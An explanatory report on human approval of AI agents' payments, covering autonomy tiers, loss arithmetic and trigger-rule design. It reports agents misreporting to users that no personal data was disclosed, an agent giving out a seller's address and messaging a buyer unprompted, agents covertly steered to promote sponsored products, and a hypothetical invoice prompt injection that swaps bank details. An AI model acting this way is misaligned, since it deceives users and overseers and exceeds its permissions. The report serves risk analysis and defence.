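# AI agents that need human approval for transactions: remaining risks, approval design and audit

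## What a supervised agent is and how a transaction passes through it

An AI agent is an AI system that plans over several steps and acts through tools such as browsers, databases and payment interfaces. If someone asks a chatbot about a supplier's bill, it returns text that the person can use or ignore. An agent with the right tools can open the bill, find the matching order and send the payment. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) describes this ability to act directly on connected systems as the important difference from earlier generative AI.

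Definitions of an AI agent differ slightly. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) counts any AI system with tools that let it take actions. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), also requires some independent planning over multiple steps towards a user's goal. It lists an agent's main parts as a language model that does the reasoning, written instructions, a memory and tools. The tools matter most for payments, because a model with no tool that reaches a payment system can propose payments but cannot make them.

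A transaction is an action that moves money or creates an obligation, such as a payment, purchase, refund or trade. Transactions are often hard to reverse, so some firms add an approval step, where execution pauses until a person, the approver, accepts, rejects or changes the proposed transaction. The approval request is what the approver sees and decides on. A supervised agent carries out a multi-step task but needs a person's approval before each material action, meaning one with real consequences. An autonomous agent completes transactions within set limits without anyone approving them at the time.

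Any agent that reads outside material, such as invoices, may encounter prompt injection, which is the use of hidden instructions in that material intended to divert the agent from its user's purpose.

### One invoice from start to finish

For example, a firm might use an agent to read supplier invoices, match them to orders and prepare payments. An employee in the accounts department approves each payment. A supplier's invoice for $4,800 passes through seven stages.

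1. Instruction. Before any invoice arrives, the finance manager tells the agent to watch the invoice mailbox, match each invoice to an order and prepare payment for the due date. The manager also sets its permissions. The agent can read the mailbox, the orders and the supplier list, and it can write draft payments. It cannot release one.
2. Reading. The supplier emails a PDF. The agent picks up the email, and text-recognition software extracts the supplier's name, the amount, the due date and the bank account.
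3. Matching. The agent looks up the supplier in the firm's records and finds an order for 1,200 cartons at $4 each, along with the warehouse's note that the cartons arrived. The figures agree.
4. Proposal. The agent drafts a payment of $4,800 to the supplier and sends the employee an approval request. Everything stops at this point.
5. Approval. The employee reads the request and accepts it. A rejection would end the matter, and a correction would change the draft.
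6. Execution. The firm's payment software, an ordinary program with no AI in it, confirms that an approval exists and instructs the bank. The bank moves the money.
7. Record. The software stores the invoice, the draft, the employee's name, the decision and the time.

Commercial products already handle much of this process. Microsoft's *Payables Agent overview* describes an agent in Business Central, the company's accounting and operations software for smaller firms. The agent monitors a mailbox, extracts invoice data, identifies the supplier and drafts the purchase invoice for a human supervisor to check. Dynamics Communities' *Purchase Order Matching with the Business Central Payables Agent* reports that version 27.3 added three-way matching, which compares the invoice, the order and the goods received.

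If the agent cannot identify the supplier, it stops and asks. The supervisor can tell it to create a new supplier record, but no invoice from that supplier goes through until a person unblocks the record. Microsoft notes that firms usually approve a new supplier and its bank account by calling the supplier's finance department, and that the agent has no part in that check. According to Microsoft's *FAQ for Payables Agent*, the agent only creates drafts and never posts an invoice to the accounts without explicit human approval. It works under its own user identity, so the records separate its actions from those of employees, and a timeline shows each step it took. Unlike Microsoft's agent, the agent in the running example drafts the payment as well as the invoice entry.

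### The autonomy tiers

People graded machines by how much they do alone long before AI agents existed. The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice to Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale for remotely controlling undersea equipment, and cites the levels of driving automation as proof that regulation can be based on such a scale. Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026) propose a version for finance in *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, a working draft whose first author is a former acting head of the US regulator of national banks. They define each tier by what the agent does and by the fallback, meaning who or what takes over when the agent cannot continue. Their scale applies to the invoice agent as follows.

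| Tier | What the agent does | Fallback when it cannot continue | The invoice agent at this tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| T0 | Reads or suggests, and cannot act | Not applicable: the person is doing the task | Summarises the invoice; the employee checks the order and pays |
| T1 | Helps with single actions, each of which a person starts | The person, continuously | Fills in one payment form when the employee asks |
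| T2 | Carries out a multi-step task inside strict limits; a person approves every material action and sees the specific resource it will affect | The person, continuously | Reads, matches and drafts; the employee approves each payment |
| T3 | Handles the whole task inside its limits; asks for help when it is uncertain or a defined hazard appears | The person, once the system has asked and handed over | Pays invoices that match; passes on a mismatch or an unknown supplier |
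| T4 | Acts inside its limits with no approval at the time; software blocks everything outside them | The system, which goes into a tested safe state as far as possible; a person hears afterwards | Pays listed suppliers up to a cap; holds everything else |

Hsu and colleagues add a status, U, for a deployment whose limits or fallback nobody has specified. They treat U as a defect and require the firm to fix it, suspend the agent or accept the risk in writing.

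The supervised agent belongs at T2. The example given for that tier is a loan agent that pulls credit records, verifies income and fills in the application, but pauses before each write to the bank's systems. The tier describes a deployment, not a product, so the same software can be at T2 in one firm and T3 in another, perhaps with only a setting changed. Microsoft says it intends to make some of the human steps in its invoice process optional in time.

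A simple way to tell T2 from T3 is to ask what happens when nobody responds. At T2 the $4,800 stays in the account until the employee says yes, whereas at T3 it leaves unless the agent finds a reason to ask. At T3, mistakes that the agent doesn't recognise therefore never reach a person. Even when the agent asks for help at the right time, the employee is new to the problem and needs time to understand it. Hsu and colleagues see this handoff as the main risk of T3. In their view, the boundary also depends on behaviour, so a T2 deployment becomes a T3 one if the approver accepts everything by reflex, however it is configured. This draws on automation research going back to Lisanne Bainbridge's work in 1983, which found that people who watch over a competent machine become a poor fallback for it.

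At T4, unlike T3, a person is no longer the fallback. The system must be able to halt a dangerous action, limit the damage, preserve the data and roll back changes without relying on an employee to step in quickly and competently. Some work leaves no alternative to this arrangement. Hsu and colleagues' example of T4 is card-fraud software, which approves or declines a purchase within milliseconds.

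*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) presents a different scale, based on the user's role, that many later documents borrow. The five roles, in order of rising agent autonomy, are operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. An operator directs the work and calls on the agent for help. A collaborator shares the planning and execution with the agent. A consultant gives advice and preferences while the agent leads. An observer can only watch and use an emergency off-switch.

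The term "approver" can mislead readers who are used to the T tiers. On the five-level scale, it names the fourth level, where the agent contacts the user only when it meets an obstacle it cannot resolve, such as a missing password or a consequential action that needs a signature. The employee in the invoice example resembles this approver because they take no part in the planning, but the deployment is at T2 because every payment needs their approval. IMDA adapts the same scale into four levels and separates the cases by what needs approval. An agent that must ask before making a payment is at the second level, where agent and human collaborate, while one that must ask only for payments above a preset amount is at the third. With a threshold of $5,000, the agent would pay the $4,800 invoice without approval.

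Feng and colleagues consider the approver role ideal for work with many lower-stakes decisions, where an error does little harm. Approving a $4,800 payment may not be such a decision, because the money could go to the wrong account. They also list "meaningless rubber stamping" among the role's unsolved problems.

### Supervised and autonomous deployment

In practice, the two kinds of deployment differ in whether an approval covers one transaction or a rule for future ones. The *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, or AP2, a technical specification for purchases by shopping agents, supports both. When the user is present, they see the finished checkout and approve that purchase and its payment. For purchases made while the user is absent, the user approves constraints in advance, and the agent later assembles a purchase that meets them and signs it with its own key. In both modes, the user's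 authorisation is a mandate, a digitally signed record of what the agent may buy or pay. A purchase can also switch modes. In one of AP2's *Flow Examples*, the merchant returns an error because a constraint remains unresolved, and the user comes back to approve the final purchase.

Products on the market differ in the same way. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng et al., 2026) documented thirty prominent agents as they stood at the end of 2025. OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent required approval for sensitive operations such as checkout. Perplexity's browser agent, Comet, acted on its own once a user had given it a task. Four of the thirty stopped for approval only at high-risk steps such as logins and payments. Breeze, a tool from the software company HubSpot that lets businesses build their own agents, required approval of actions by default, but an agent that starts automatically when data changes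 could run in the background without approval.

Some human supervision was still usual in early 2026, at least among users of one developer's models. Anthropic analysed 998,481 tool calls, the single actions agents take through their tools, from customers' software running on its Claude models. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of them, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible. These figures come from Claude's own classifications of single calls, and "involved in some way" is a much looser condition than T2 approval. Nearly half of the calls came from software engineering and no more than a few percent from finance, so the averages mostly describe work in which errors are easy to undo.

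The same study shows people moving from supervised towards autonomous use as they gain experience. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, have to approve each action unless they change the settings. Those with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, rising to more than 40% by 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic reads this as users shifting from approving every step to watching and stepping in when needed. That works for code, which a programmer can usually restore, but interrupting an agent a minute after it has made a bank transfer is much less useful.

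### Autonomy and the power to act

An agent's risk depends partly on how much it does without a person and partly on what it is able to do. Feng and colleagues call the first autonomy and the second agency. In their example, an agent that can use only a calculator but runs all day in the background with nobody watching has high autonomy and very little agency. An agent with many tools that keeps asking its user for feedback has more agency but less autonomy. IMDA makes the same distinction between autonomy and "action-space", the range of actions that an agent's tools and permissions allow.

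Hsu and colleagues classify actions on a separate axis, with twelve classes that range from reading data to creating further agents. They write that, on this axis alone, a fully autonomous agent that can only read poses less risk than an assistant that drafts a wire transfer for one-click approval. The reading agent cannot move the firm's money, while a single careless approval of the assistant's draft could send an irreversible payment. The comparison leaves out how sensitive the data an agent reads is, and they accept that access to confidential data can raise the risk of a read-only agent considerably.

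In Anthropic's usage data, more autonomous actions are not always riskier. Its researchers had Claude score groups of similar tool calls from 1 to 10 for autonomy and for risk. Automated cryptocurrency trading scored 7.7 for autonomy and 2.2 for risk, though Anthropic could not tell whether the trades were real. Retrieving patients' medical records for a user scored lower for autonomy (3.2) but higher for risk (4.4).

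An approval step lowers an agent's autonomy without reducing what it can do once approved. Feng and colleagues compare an agent that can earn money alone with one that can do so only after a simple approval from its user. A safety framework that tests what an agent can complete unaided would rate the second as safer, yet the risks are similar if the user simply approves.

Hsu and colleagues argue that a well-built T4 deployment, with safe-state behaviour that the firm has tested, may be safer than a T3 deployment whose human fallback is unreliable. Their argument is based on design, and they leave field trials for later. The same reasoning applies to a nominal T2 agent with an inattentive approver, and simple arithmetic shows when it holds.

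Suppose an approver stops a share *c* of bad requests (the catch rate), and *n* bad requests of $4,800 each arrive in a day. The expected daily loss is *n* × (1 − *c*) × $4,800. An approver who catches half of them lets through $2,400 on average when there is one such request, and $24,000 when there are ten. Now suppose a T4 agent can pay only suppliers whose accounts the firm has verified, and no more than $2,000 a day in total. It can lose at most $2,000 a day, however many bad invoices arrive and whoever reviews them. With one bad request a day, the approver's expected loss is below $2,000 only if the catch rate is above about 58%. With ten, the catch rate must be above about 96%.

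The drawback of the cap is that the T4 agent cannot pay the $4,800 invoice at all, so a person has to handle it. A firm can also combine hard limits with approval. Hsu and colleagues describe a bank's payment-exceptions agent at T2 that has no permission to move funds or contact customers. If that agent attempts a transfer, software blocks the call and logs it, even if the approver is approving every request without scrutiny.

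## Risks that an approval step does not remove

An approver can stop only the bad transactions that reach them. Some never do, perhaps because the trigger rule, which decides what goes to an approver, lets them through, or because the approver once gave standing permission for all later transactions of the same kind. The approver will also miss some of the bad transactions that do reach them.

Suppose an agent proposes *N* transactions. A share *p* of them are bad, and each bad one that goes through costs *L* on average. A share *b* of the bad ones never reach the approver, who misses a share *m* of the rest (the miss rate, or one minus the catch rate). Then:

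Expected loss = *N* × *p* × *L* × [*b* + (1 − *b*) × *m*]

*N* × *p* × *L* is the loss with no approval step, and the bracketed term is the share of that loss that remains with an approver in place. In an invented example, a firm's agent proposes 10,000 transactions a year, of which 0.5% are bad, with a mean loss of $400 each. If 2% of the bad transactions bypass approval, then one of the 50 does so and the other 49 reach the approver.

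| Miss rate *m* | Bad transactions that go through, on average | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | $400 |
| 0.25 | 13.25 | $5,300 |
| 0.85 | 42.65 | $17,060 |
| No approval step | 50 | $20,000 |

A firm has to measure its miss rate because it cannot infer the rate from the design of the approval step. The rate also affects which other repairs are worth making. Closing the bypass completely would save $300 a year at a miss rate of 0.25 but only $60 at 0.85, because a poor approver would probably accept the extra bad request sent for approval.

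A better agent lowers *p*, which cuts the loss in the same proportion however good the approver is. In *Agent Money Benchmark*, Chen, Hsieh and Fu (2026) gave twelve AI models a wallet and 80 small purchasing tasks, with simulated sellers, some of them dishonest, and no human approver. Three models made no payment or budget errors, while Beam 1.0 made at least one such error in ten tasks. The tasks contained deliberate traps, so these rates are a poor guide to *p* in ordinary business. The researchers' company, BlockRun, runs the gateway through which it tested the models.

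The equation omits the approver's time and the good payments they stop by mistake. An approver who reviews all 9,950 good transactions and wrongly stops 2% of them (the false rejection rate) will block 199. The equation also uses one mean loss, although the requests an approver misses may be larger than the ones they catch. Because it gives an average, it does not show the risk of errors occurring together, as when one altered bank account in a supplier's record misdirects every later payment to that supplier. It also holds *m* constant as *N* grows, although approvers tire as they review more requests.

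The equation's largest omission is bad transactions that the approver could not, even in principle, have recognized as bad. If an approver receives every request and judges each one perfectly on what it shows, *b* and *m* are both 0 and the equation gives a loss of zero, but several kinds of harm would still occur.

### Data disclosed before the request

An agent has to search, filter, open pages and sometimes negotiate before it can propose a transaction. Other companies' websites can log each of these actions, and an approval step at checkout comes too late to prevent that.

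Roh, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026), in *SPILLage*, gave agents shopping requests mixed with personal details that the purchase did not require, and measured how often the agents revealed those details on the live Amazon and eBay sites. In their running example, a user wants glucose test strips, and the user's emails also mention a divorce. The agent needs to know about the diabetes but could reveal the divorce by typing it into the search box or clicking a filter that refers to it. Over 1,080 runs, agents revealed irrelevant details through clicks and navigation five times as often as through text. Instructions to be more discreet did not solve the problem and sometimes made it worse. Removing the irrelevant details beforehand did help, and it also raised the agents' success at shopping by up to 17.9%.

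Those agents ran on older OpenAI models, but newer models have the same weakness. In *AgentTell*, Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues (2026) had agents read a private fact on one website, such as the user's trade union membership, and then do a task on a second website. The second site offered options tied to particular facts and a general option that worked just as well. Users had told the agents not to share personal details with any website, but the agents still picked the option that revealed the private fact in 61.1% of 7,630 sessions. They picked a given option only 1.2% of the time when they held a different fact, so chance and habit explain little of this. Results depended heavily on the kind of fact. For example, agents often revealed a user's subscription tier but rarely which bank the user had an account with. The websites were simple synthetic ones, and agents may behave differently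 on real sites.

In 34.5% of the sessions with a leak, the agent told the user in its closing message that it had disclosed no personal information. If an approval request included such a message, even a careful approver would read a false statement and have no way to check it.

Disclosure can also affect the price. *When Agents Shop for You* (2026) defines "preference leakage" as an agent unintentionally revealing a buyer's private valuation to the seller. Someone who tells an agent that they would pay up to $200 for headphones may receive an approval request for $190. The headphones are the right ones and the price is within the limit, but the approver cannot tell whether the seller would have accepted $150 without knowing the limit.

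In September 2026, Matt Robb, a content creator in Toronto, let Meta's AI agent, Muse, handle the sale of a keyboard on Facebook Marketplace. *An AI agent sent a stranger to a man's house* (Sataua, 2026) reports that Muse agreed a deal and gave the buyer Robb's address. When the buyer arrived late at night, Muse sent a message from Robb's account saying he was there. Robb knew nothing about the visit. Sood (2026), in *This Meta Muse incident is a scary warning about trusting AI agents*, says it was unclear whether Muse had exceeded its permissions or acted within them. Either way, a rule that required approval only for payments would not have protected the address.

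Rejecting a purchase does not recover the data an agent has already seen. Ebrahim Bagheri of the University of Toronto told Sataua that a user can later withdraw an agent's access to a card account, but there is "no taking back" that data. Giving the agent less data is more reliable protection. IMDA describes a payroll agent at Terminal 3, a data-privacy company in Hong Kong. The agent never receives salaries or bank account numbers, which stay inside secure hardware. The hardware does the sensitive calculations and returns only reference codes and general reasons for any flag.

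### Choices narrowed before the approver sees them

A shopping agent might look through 200 listings and propose one. The approver can judge whether that product is acceptable but usually not whether it was the best, because the request does not show the other 199.

An agent that searches poorly can cause problems even when no one intends harm. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) tested how leading models choose among products and found that they strongly favoured certain positions on the page, though the positions differed between models. An "Overall Pick" tag from the platform made a product much more likely to be chosen, while a "Sponsored" tag made it less likely. Agents may therefore resist labelled advertising, which makes unlabelled influence more of a concern.

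*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) suggests how strong unlabelled influence can be. In its experiment, 2,012 people shopped with the help of AI models. When the researchers instructed the models to promote sponsored products, 61.2% of participants chose one, compared with 22.4% under ordinary search placement. When sponsored products were only listed first in the chat, 26.8% chose one, so most of the effect came from the persuasion. Participants mostly did not notice it. They made the final choice themselves, which is as much control as any approval step provides.

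The influence can come even earlier, in the questions an assistant asks. Suppose its operator earns money from a laptop with a long battery life. The assistant can ask how important battery life is and never mention weight. The user answers truthfully, the recommendation software follows the answers, and the user still gets a laptop that is too heavy. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) examines this mechanism in a synthetic test and makes no claim about how often it affects real shoppers.

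Some evidence suggests that users can defend themselves. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) reports that adding a request of about thirty tokens (roughly two dozen words) removed the bias towards sponsored products in all twelve models tested. The remedy did not apply to harmful sponsored products. Users also have to think of making the request, and those who do not notice the persuasion have little reason to.

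Criminals can also affect which options reach the approver. The shoe brand Russell & Bromley went into administration in January 2026, and after its new owner took down the standalone website, fraudsters set up copies. *AI is Becoming a Fraud Intermediary. Are Payment Rules Ready?*, a commentary from the British security think tank RUSI, reports that a scam-checking service found some of the copies in ChatGPT's answers to shopping questions that June. An approval request based on such an answer could show the right brand and shoe at a believable price, even though the shop is fake.

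Prompt injection exploits the same weakness. In a hypothetical example from RUSI, an emailed invoice contains hidden instructions for a small firm's agent to use new bank details. The example has no approver, and adding one would help only if they could compare the new account with one the firm had already verified. If this happened with the $4,800 invoice described earlier, the supplier's name, the order and the amount would be correct, and only the account number would be wrong.

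### Authorised, delivered and wrong

A purchase can match its approval exactly and still not meet the user's needs. *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?* (Wagman, 2026) gives the hypothetical example of an agent planning a family holiday for $5,000. The agent books non-refundable flights on the wrong weekend and a hotel 40 minutes from the beach, then accepts an airline's counteroffer that drops the checked bags. Every payment is authorised, and every merchant delivers what the agent ordered.

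Some of these mistakes would be visible at an approval step. A parent who remembers the dates could spot the mistake with the flights. The hotel mistake is harder to spot, because a request showing the hotel's name, price and star rating contains nothing false or suspicious. To object, the approver must know where the beach is and remember that it mattered. An approver can therefore judge the request correctly and still approve the wrong purchase. Signed mandates have the same limit. Wagman points out that a signature proves what the user authorised but cannot prove that the agent understood what the user wanted.

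In November 2026, Matt Smith, a tech investor, gave an agent a photo of a shopping list and then checked out the cart it had filled. The delivery included 72 eggs, in four cartons of 18. *AI Agent Can’t Explain Why It Randomly Ordered its Human Meat Proxy* (Landymore, 2026) reports from Smith's screenshots that the agent first suggested it had misread the line for eggs, and Smith replied that the list had no such line. If the cart displayed the cartons, this was partly an ordinary miss, which belongs in *m*. But plenty of people buy eggs, so the mistake could be found only by comparing the cart with the list.

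In a business, an error made several steps before approval can cause an agent to request something the business doesn't need. IMDA gives the example of an agent that invents an inventory figure, which later steps then use to reorder too much or too little stock. The manager who approves the order may not notice the error, because the quantity agrees with the stock record, the supplier is known and the price is normal.

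One remedy is to record more of what the user wants. Wagman argues that a mandate should include priorities, acceptable trade-offs and conditions under which the agent must ask, such as "nothing nonrefundable without asking me." Such a mandate would catch the problem with the flights, but it would still omit preferences that the user never thought to write down.

### Payments that add up

Approvers normally judge transactions one at a time, but a budget applies to their total. *Compositional Policy Violations* (Kurady, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that buys office supplies. It needs approval for any purchase above $100, and the firm wants to spend no more than $250 a day. The agent buys three items at $90 each. None of the purchases needs approval, but together they cost $270, which exceeds the daily limit.

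Sending each $90 purchase to an approver would not necessarily help. If the request shows only the item and its price, the right answer is yes each time, even when the purchases together exceed a spending limit. Kurady and colleagues argue that a check on single steps cannot detect such a breach, however accurate it is, because the evidence lies in the whole sequence. Their example is an illustration, not a measurement, but the argument does not depend on how often such breaches happen. Software or a person with access to the earlier purchases has to keep a running total.

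The same limitation applies to software that authorises payments between agents on blockchains. *SoK* (2026), a survey of such systems, describes authorisation as a check on individual transactions that does not track total spending. An agent can exceed the intended limit by repeating or splitting payments, even if each payment satisfies the rules. Several agents acting together under different identities can also exceed it.

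An agent's total spending can grow without the agent planning it. In *Agent Money Benchmark*, some simulated sellers asked agents to pay again for data they had already bought, and the agents paid in 52 of 108 cases. One of the repeat charges was a tenth of a cent, which would not alarm any approver. An approver would have needed the purchase history to spot the duplicate. Claude Opus 5.5 refused all nine repeat charges it met, while Claude Sonnet 5.5, from the same developer, paid all nine.

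Technical faults can also produce duplicates. When a payment fails, software often tries again, and a unique reference called an idempotency key lets the payment system recognise the second attempt as a repeat. *Agentic Commerce Bench* (2026) simulates traffic using measured production parameters. In that traffic, 20.3% of settlements fail, 70% of the failures lead to a retry, and 65% of the retries lack the original key and pay twice. Multiplying these rates gives about nine double payments per hundred settlements, with no attacker involved. This can happen even when the approver correctly approved a single purchase.

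### Waiting for the approver

An agent that needs approval stops until somebody answers. *Adaptive KV Retention for LLM Agents at Human-Approval Timescales* (2026), a paper on the computer memory that paused agents occupy, notes that human approvals can take minutes to hours. It cites data showing that people typically take tens of minutes to reply to email.

Averages give a misleading picture of this wait. *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* (2026) sets out a simple model for regulated finance in which every case takes the automated processing time, and cases that need a person also take a waiting time. With invented figures of one minute for processing, four hours for the wait and a tenth of cases going to a person, the mean is 25 minutes, but nine in ten cases finish in one minute and the rest take just over four hours. If every transaction needs approval, as at T2, they all wait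 for a person.

Delays get longer when several agents depend on one person. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) models a person who is available in each period with probability *a* and can answer one question at a time. If a task has *x* periods of work left and its question is answered in period *t*, the task finishes no earlier than the larger of *x* and *t*. Waiting therefore adds no delay while the agent still has other work to do. If *a* is one quarter and a period is an hour, the first answer comes after four hours on average and the second after eight. The model covers questions that agents ask during their work. When an agent requests approval for a finished payment, little work remains, so almost all of the wait is delay.

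How much a slow approval matters depends on the transaction. A supplier's invoice due in 30 days can probably wait two days for an absent approver, but a price quote that expires in ten minutes cannot. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) reports that 66% of deployed agents in its survey were allowed response times of minutes or longer, and another 17% had no explicit limit. Most of the uses described in interviews were background work where the agent was still faster than the person it replaced. The survey covered only the agents' speed, so it does not show that the same firms would accept a two-day wait for approval.

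IMDA recommends denying an action by default when the human supervisor is unreachable. This prevents an unapproved payment, but an approver's holiday can then cause a late fee, a lost discount or a missed payroll. A firm can reduce the risk by naming a deputy, though the deputy may know less about the transactions. The loss equation excludes these harms because it assigns no loss to a payment that never happens.

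### False assurance and misplaced blame

An approval step can also create risk. First, a firm that believes it is protected may take on more risk. In the invented example, suppose the firm is willing to lose $20,000 a year. Its managers assume a miss rate of 0.25, so they triple the volume to 30,000 transactions and expect to lose $15,900. If the true miss rate is 0.85, the firm loses $51,180, more than two and a half times what it would have lost at the old volume with no approver.

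Hsu and colleagues regard the autonomy level of an agent under human approval as one of the hardest claims to evaluate, because approvals can become reflexive. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that long use of AI systems wears down the attention and skill that oversight needs, so approvers get worse at the job by doing it. Their position paper draws much of its evidence from programming, writing and older forms of automation. It does not measure whether people who approve payments decline in the same way, but it gives firms a reason to check.

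The second added risk falls on the approver. Mitchell and colleagues observe that developers and official guidance tell users to review outputs and prevent harm, but current products give them few ways to do so. An approver is expected to judge each step as an expert would and foresee its consequences, often without seeing what the agent read or rejected along the way.

An approval record may make the approver look more responsible than they were. For example, if a paid promotion had steered the invoice agent towards an expensive supplier months earlier, the payment record would still show that an employee approved the invoice. Someone else may be legally liable for the loss, but a manager looking for the cause will find the employee's name on the approval. This gives employees a reason to protect themselves by rejecting anything unfamiliar, which raises the false rejection rate.

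### Whether approval still limits speed and scale

One argument for approval is that, despite these risks, a person at least slows the agent down. IMDA warns that agents decide so quickly that oversight mechanisms struggle to stop unauthorised actions before they do harm. An approver who spends 30 seconds on each request can approve at most 960 in an eight-hour day, however many the agent submits.

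The approver's pace limits losses, but only loosely. If a fault made all 960 requests bad and the approver noticed nothing, the loss at $400 each would be $384,000. An approver who clicks every three seconds could let through ten times as much, so the limit protects less when the approver pays less attention.

The argument is stronger for repeated faults, but it depends on the approver judging each request independently. Suppose that the approver misses 85% of bad requests and that one rejection halts the agent. If the judgments are independent, the chance of accepting 20 bad requests in a row is 0.85 to the power of 20, or about 4%, and on average the approver would stop the agent at the sixth or seventh bad request. Even a poor approver could then prevent a runaway agent from continuing all day. But if the requests look alike, whatever led the approver to accept the first will probably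 lead them to accept the rest.

Software can limit scale without an approver. In the *APEX* (2026) experiments, automatic spending limits reduced an agent's total spending by 27.3%, or $150, compared with the same system without limits. Only 52.8% of requests succeeded, because the software blocked those that exceeded the budget. A spending cap is not affected by fatigue, but it cannot distinguish a good purchase from a bad one. A person may be able to, and that is a better reason to have an approver than the limit their slowness puts on scale.

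Neither control slows the agent before it proposes a payment. The agent can search, click and reveal personal details at full speed while the approver is still reading an earlier request.

Firms also face commercial pressure to remove the approval step. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT Wallet in November 2026, every purchase needed the user's approval. Wagman predicts that this requirement will not last and thinks it should not, because an agent that must always ask is only "a faster checkout button". IMDA also considers continuous human oversight of every agent workflow impractical at scale. If a firm sends only a tenth of its transactions to an approver, the approver slows only that tenth, and the rest move as fast as the software allows.

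## Choosing which transactions a person must approve

The trigger rule determines which tenth of the transactions goes to the approver. At T2 the rule can be as short as "every payment", which may suit a firm with forty invoices a day. Agents in a large bank may propose far more transactions than people can read. A Singaporean white paper, quoted in Akka's *Agentic AI for regulated finance*, calls traditional oversight of every action "operationally impossible" at the speed and volume of agents' decisions. Akka sells software for running agents, and banks and payment companies helped write the white paper, so they all have an interest in that conclusion. Still, any firm that lets some payments through without review needs a rule for choosing them.

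### How a trigger rule sorts transactions

In July 2026, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, and industry partners published a white paper that sets out a design called Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime (SAFR). The law firm Baker McKenzie (2026) notes that SAFR is neither regulatory guidance nor a statement of what supervisors expect.

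SAFR puts a checkpoint between an agent's decision and its execution. Rajah & Tann Asia's *MAS Publishes White Paper for FIs on Developing Safeguards for AI Agents* (2026) explains that each proposed action comes with a structured record of what the agent intends to do, why, and on what evidence. A component called the disposition engine compares the action with the firm's rulebook and chooses one of four outcomes: deny, escalate, auto-execute or observe. "Observe" means the action goes ahead but the software flags it for monitoring, according to Fintech News Singapore.

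With some invented limits, the $4,800 invoice would pass through such a checkpoint as follows.

1. Identification. The software confirms that a registered agent proposed the payment. It denies requests from any agent it cannot identify.
2. Classification. The software reads the payee, account and amount, and classes the action as a transfer of funds.
3. Hard limits. The agent may pay only accounts that the firm has verified, and never more than $10,000 at once. The software denies any payment that breaks either limit. This one breaks neither.
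4. Outcome. The software executes payments below $200, executes and flags those from $200 to $1,000, and escalates the rest. The $4,800 payment goes to the employee and waits.
5. Record. The software logs the proposal, the rules it applied and the outcome.

The hard limits apply before a transaction reaches the approver, so a careless approval cannot override them. Flagging suits actions that the firm can undo, because the money has left by the time anyone reads the flag.

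Escalation also has to stop the payment. According to the white paper, as quoted by Boksic (2026) in *SAFR Assumes You Have Treblle*, escalation today is often only "a notification, an email alert, or a dashboard flag", with no deadline and no audit record. The article promotes Treblle's monitoring software, but it also lists the five factors SAFR uses to calibrate outcomes: reversibility, financial materiality, severity of the effect on customers, regulatory sensitivity, and novelty or anomaly. Each firm has to set its own limits for these factors.

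A working rule can be very short. In an example from ctrlrun, a small software package for controlling agents, the agent may refund up to €500 without approval, a person decides on larger refunds up to €10,000, and the software denies anything above that. It also denies every action that the rule does not list. Each band has a lower limit of zero, because a refund of a negative amount is a charge, which a rule with only an upper limit would allow.

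### Classifying actions by whether they can be undone

IMDA names reversibility as a factor that determines risk, along with an agent's autonomy and the scope of its actions. Hsu and colleagues grade twelve classes of action by reversibility and consequence. The last column of the table below adds a possible rule for the invoice agent.

| Class | Examples | Reversibility | Possible rule for the invoice agent |
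|---|---|---|---|
| A1 Read or retrieve | Query transactions, read case files | Not applicable | Execute |
| A2 Analyse or compute | Score, simulate, reconcile | Not applicable | Execute |
| A3 Draft for a person | Emails, memos, draft filings | Fully reversible | Execute |
| A4 Recommend or route | Set priorities, recommend a decision | Fully reversible | Execute |
| A5 Write internally | Case notes, changes to customer records | Reversible | Execute, except for suppliers' bank details |
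| A6 Submit or commit internally | Close a case, merge code | Semi-reversible | Execute and flag |
| A7 Communicate externally | Notify a customer, publish | Hard to reverse | Escalate |
| A8 Transact within bounds | Place a hold, trade within a cancellation window | Partially reversible | Execute and flag |
| A9 Move funds | Release a wire transfer, settle | Irreversible | Escalate, or execute within caps |
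| A10 File with a regulator | Report suspicious activity, submit returns | Irreversible, with legal effect | Deny |
| A11 Change access or infrastructure | Alter permissions | Irreversible, and amplifies risk | Deny |
| A12 Delegate or spawn | Create further agents, grant credentials | Amplifying | Deny |

The classes are a good starting point, but a trigger rule needs more detail. A $5 payment and a $500,000 wire transfer are both A9. Changing a supplier's bank account looks like an A5 action, and an employee could change it back in seconds, but every payment made in the meantime would go to the wrong account. A firm should therefore also classify an action by what it makes possible later.

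Transactions can be harder to classify when several agents work together. Hsu and colleagues describe a chain in which one agent retrieves data, another constructs a transaction and a third submits it. No single agent carries out the whole action, so the firm has to classify the chain by its combined effect.

A firm might instead have an AI model score the risk of each action. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, tested this on 125 actions by coding agents, such as deleting files and deploying software, most of them chosen to be hard to judge. To catch every dangerous action, the model had to send nearly all the safe ones to a person too. Judgments of what was dangerous also varied. When Turan had an AI model play three reviewers with different attitudes to risk, the pragmatic one labelled 87 actions safe and the cautious one only 45. Simulated reviewers are a rough substitute for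 people, but the gap suggests that a firm should write down how much risk it will accept. For payments, much of the rule can use facts that don't require such judgment, including the amount and whether the firm has verified the account.

### When a review is worth its cost

Suppose a payment of amount *A* has a probability *p* of being bad, and a bad payment loses the whole amount. Without review, the expected loss is *pA*. An approver who catches a share *d* of bad payments saves *pdA* on average. If a review costs *c*, it is worthwhile when *pdA* is greater than *c*, which gives a threshold:

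*A* > *c* / (*p* × *d*)

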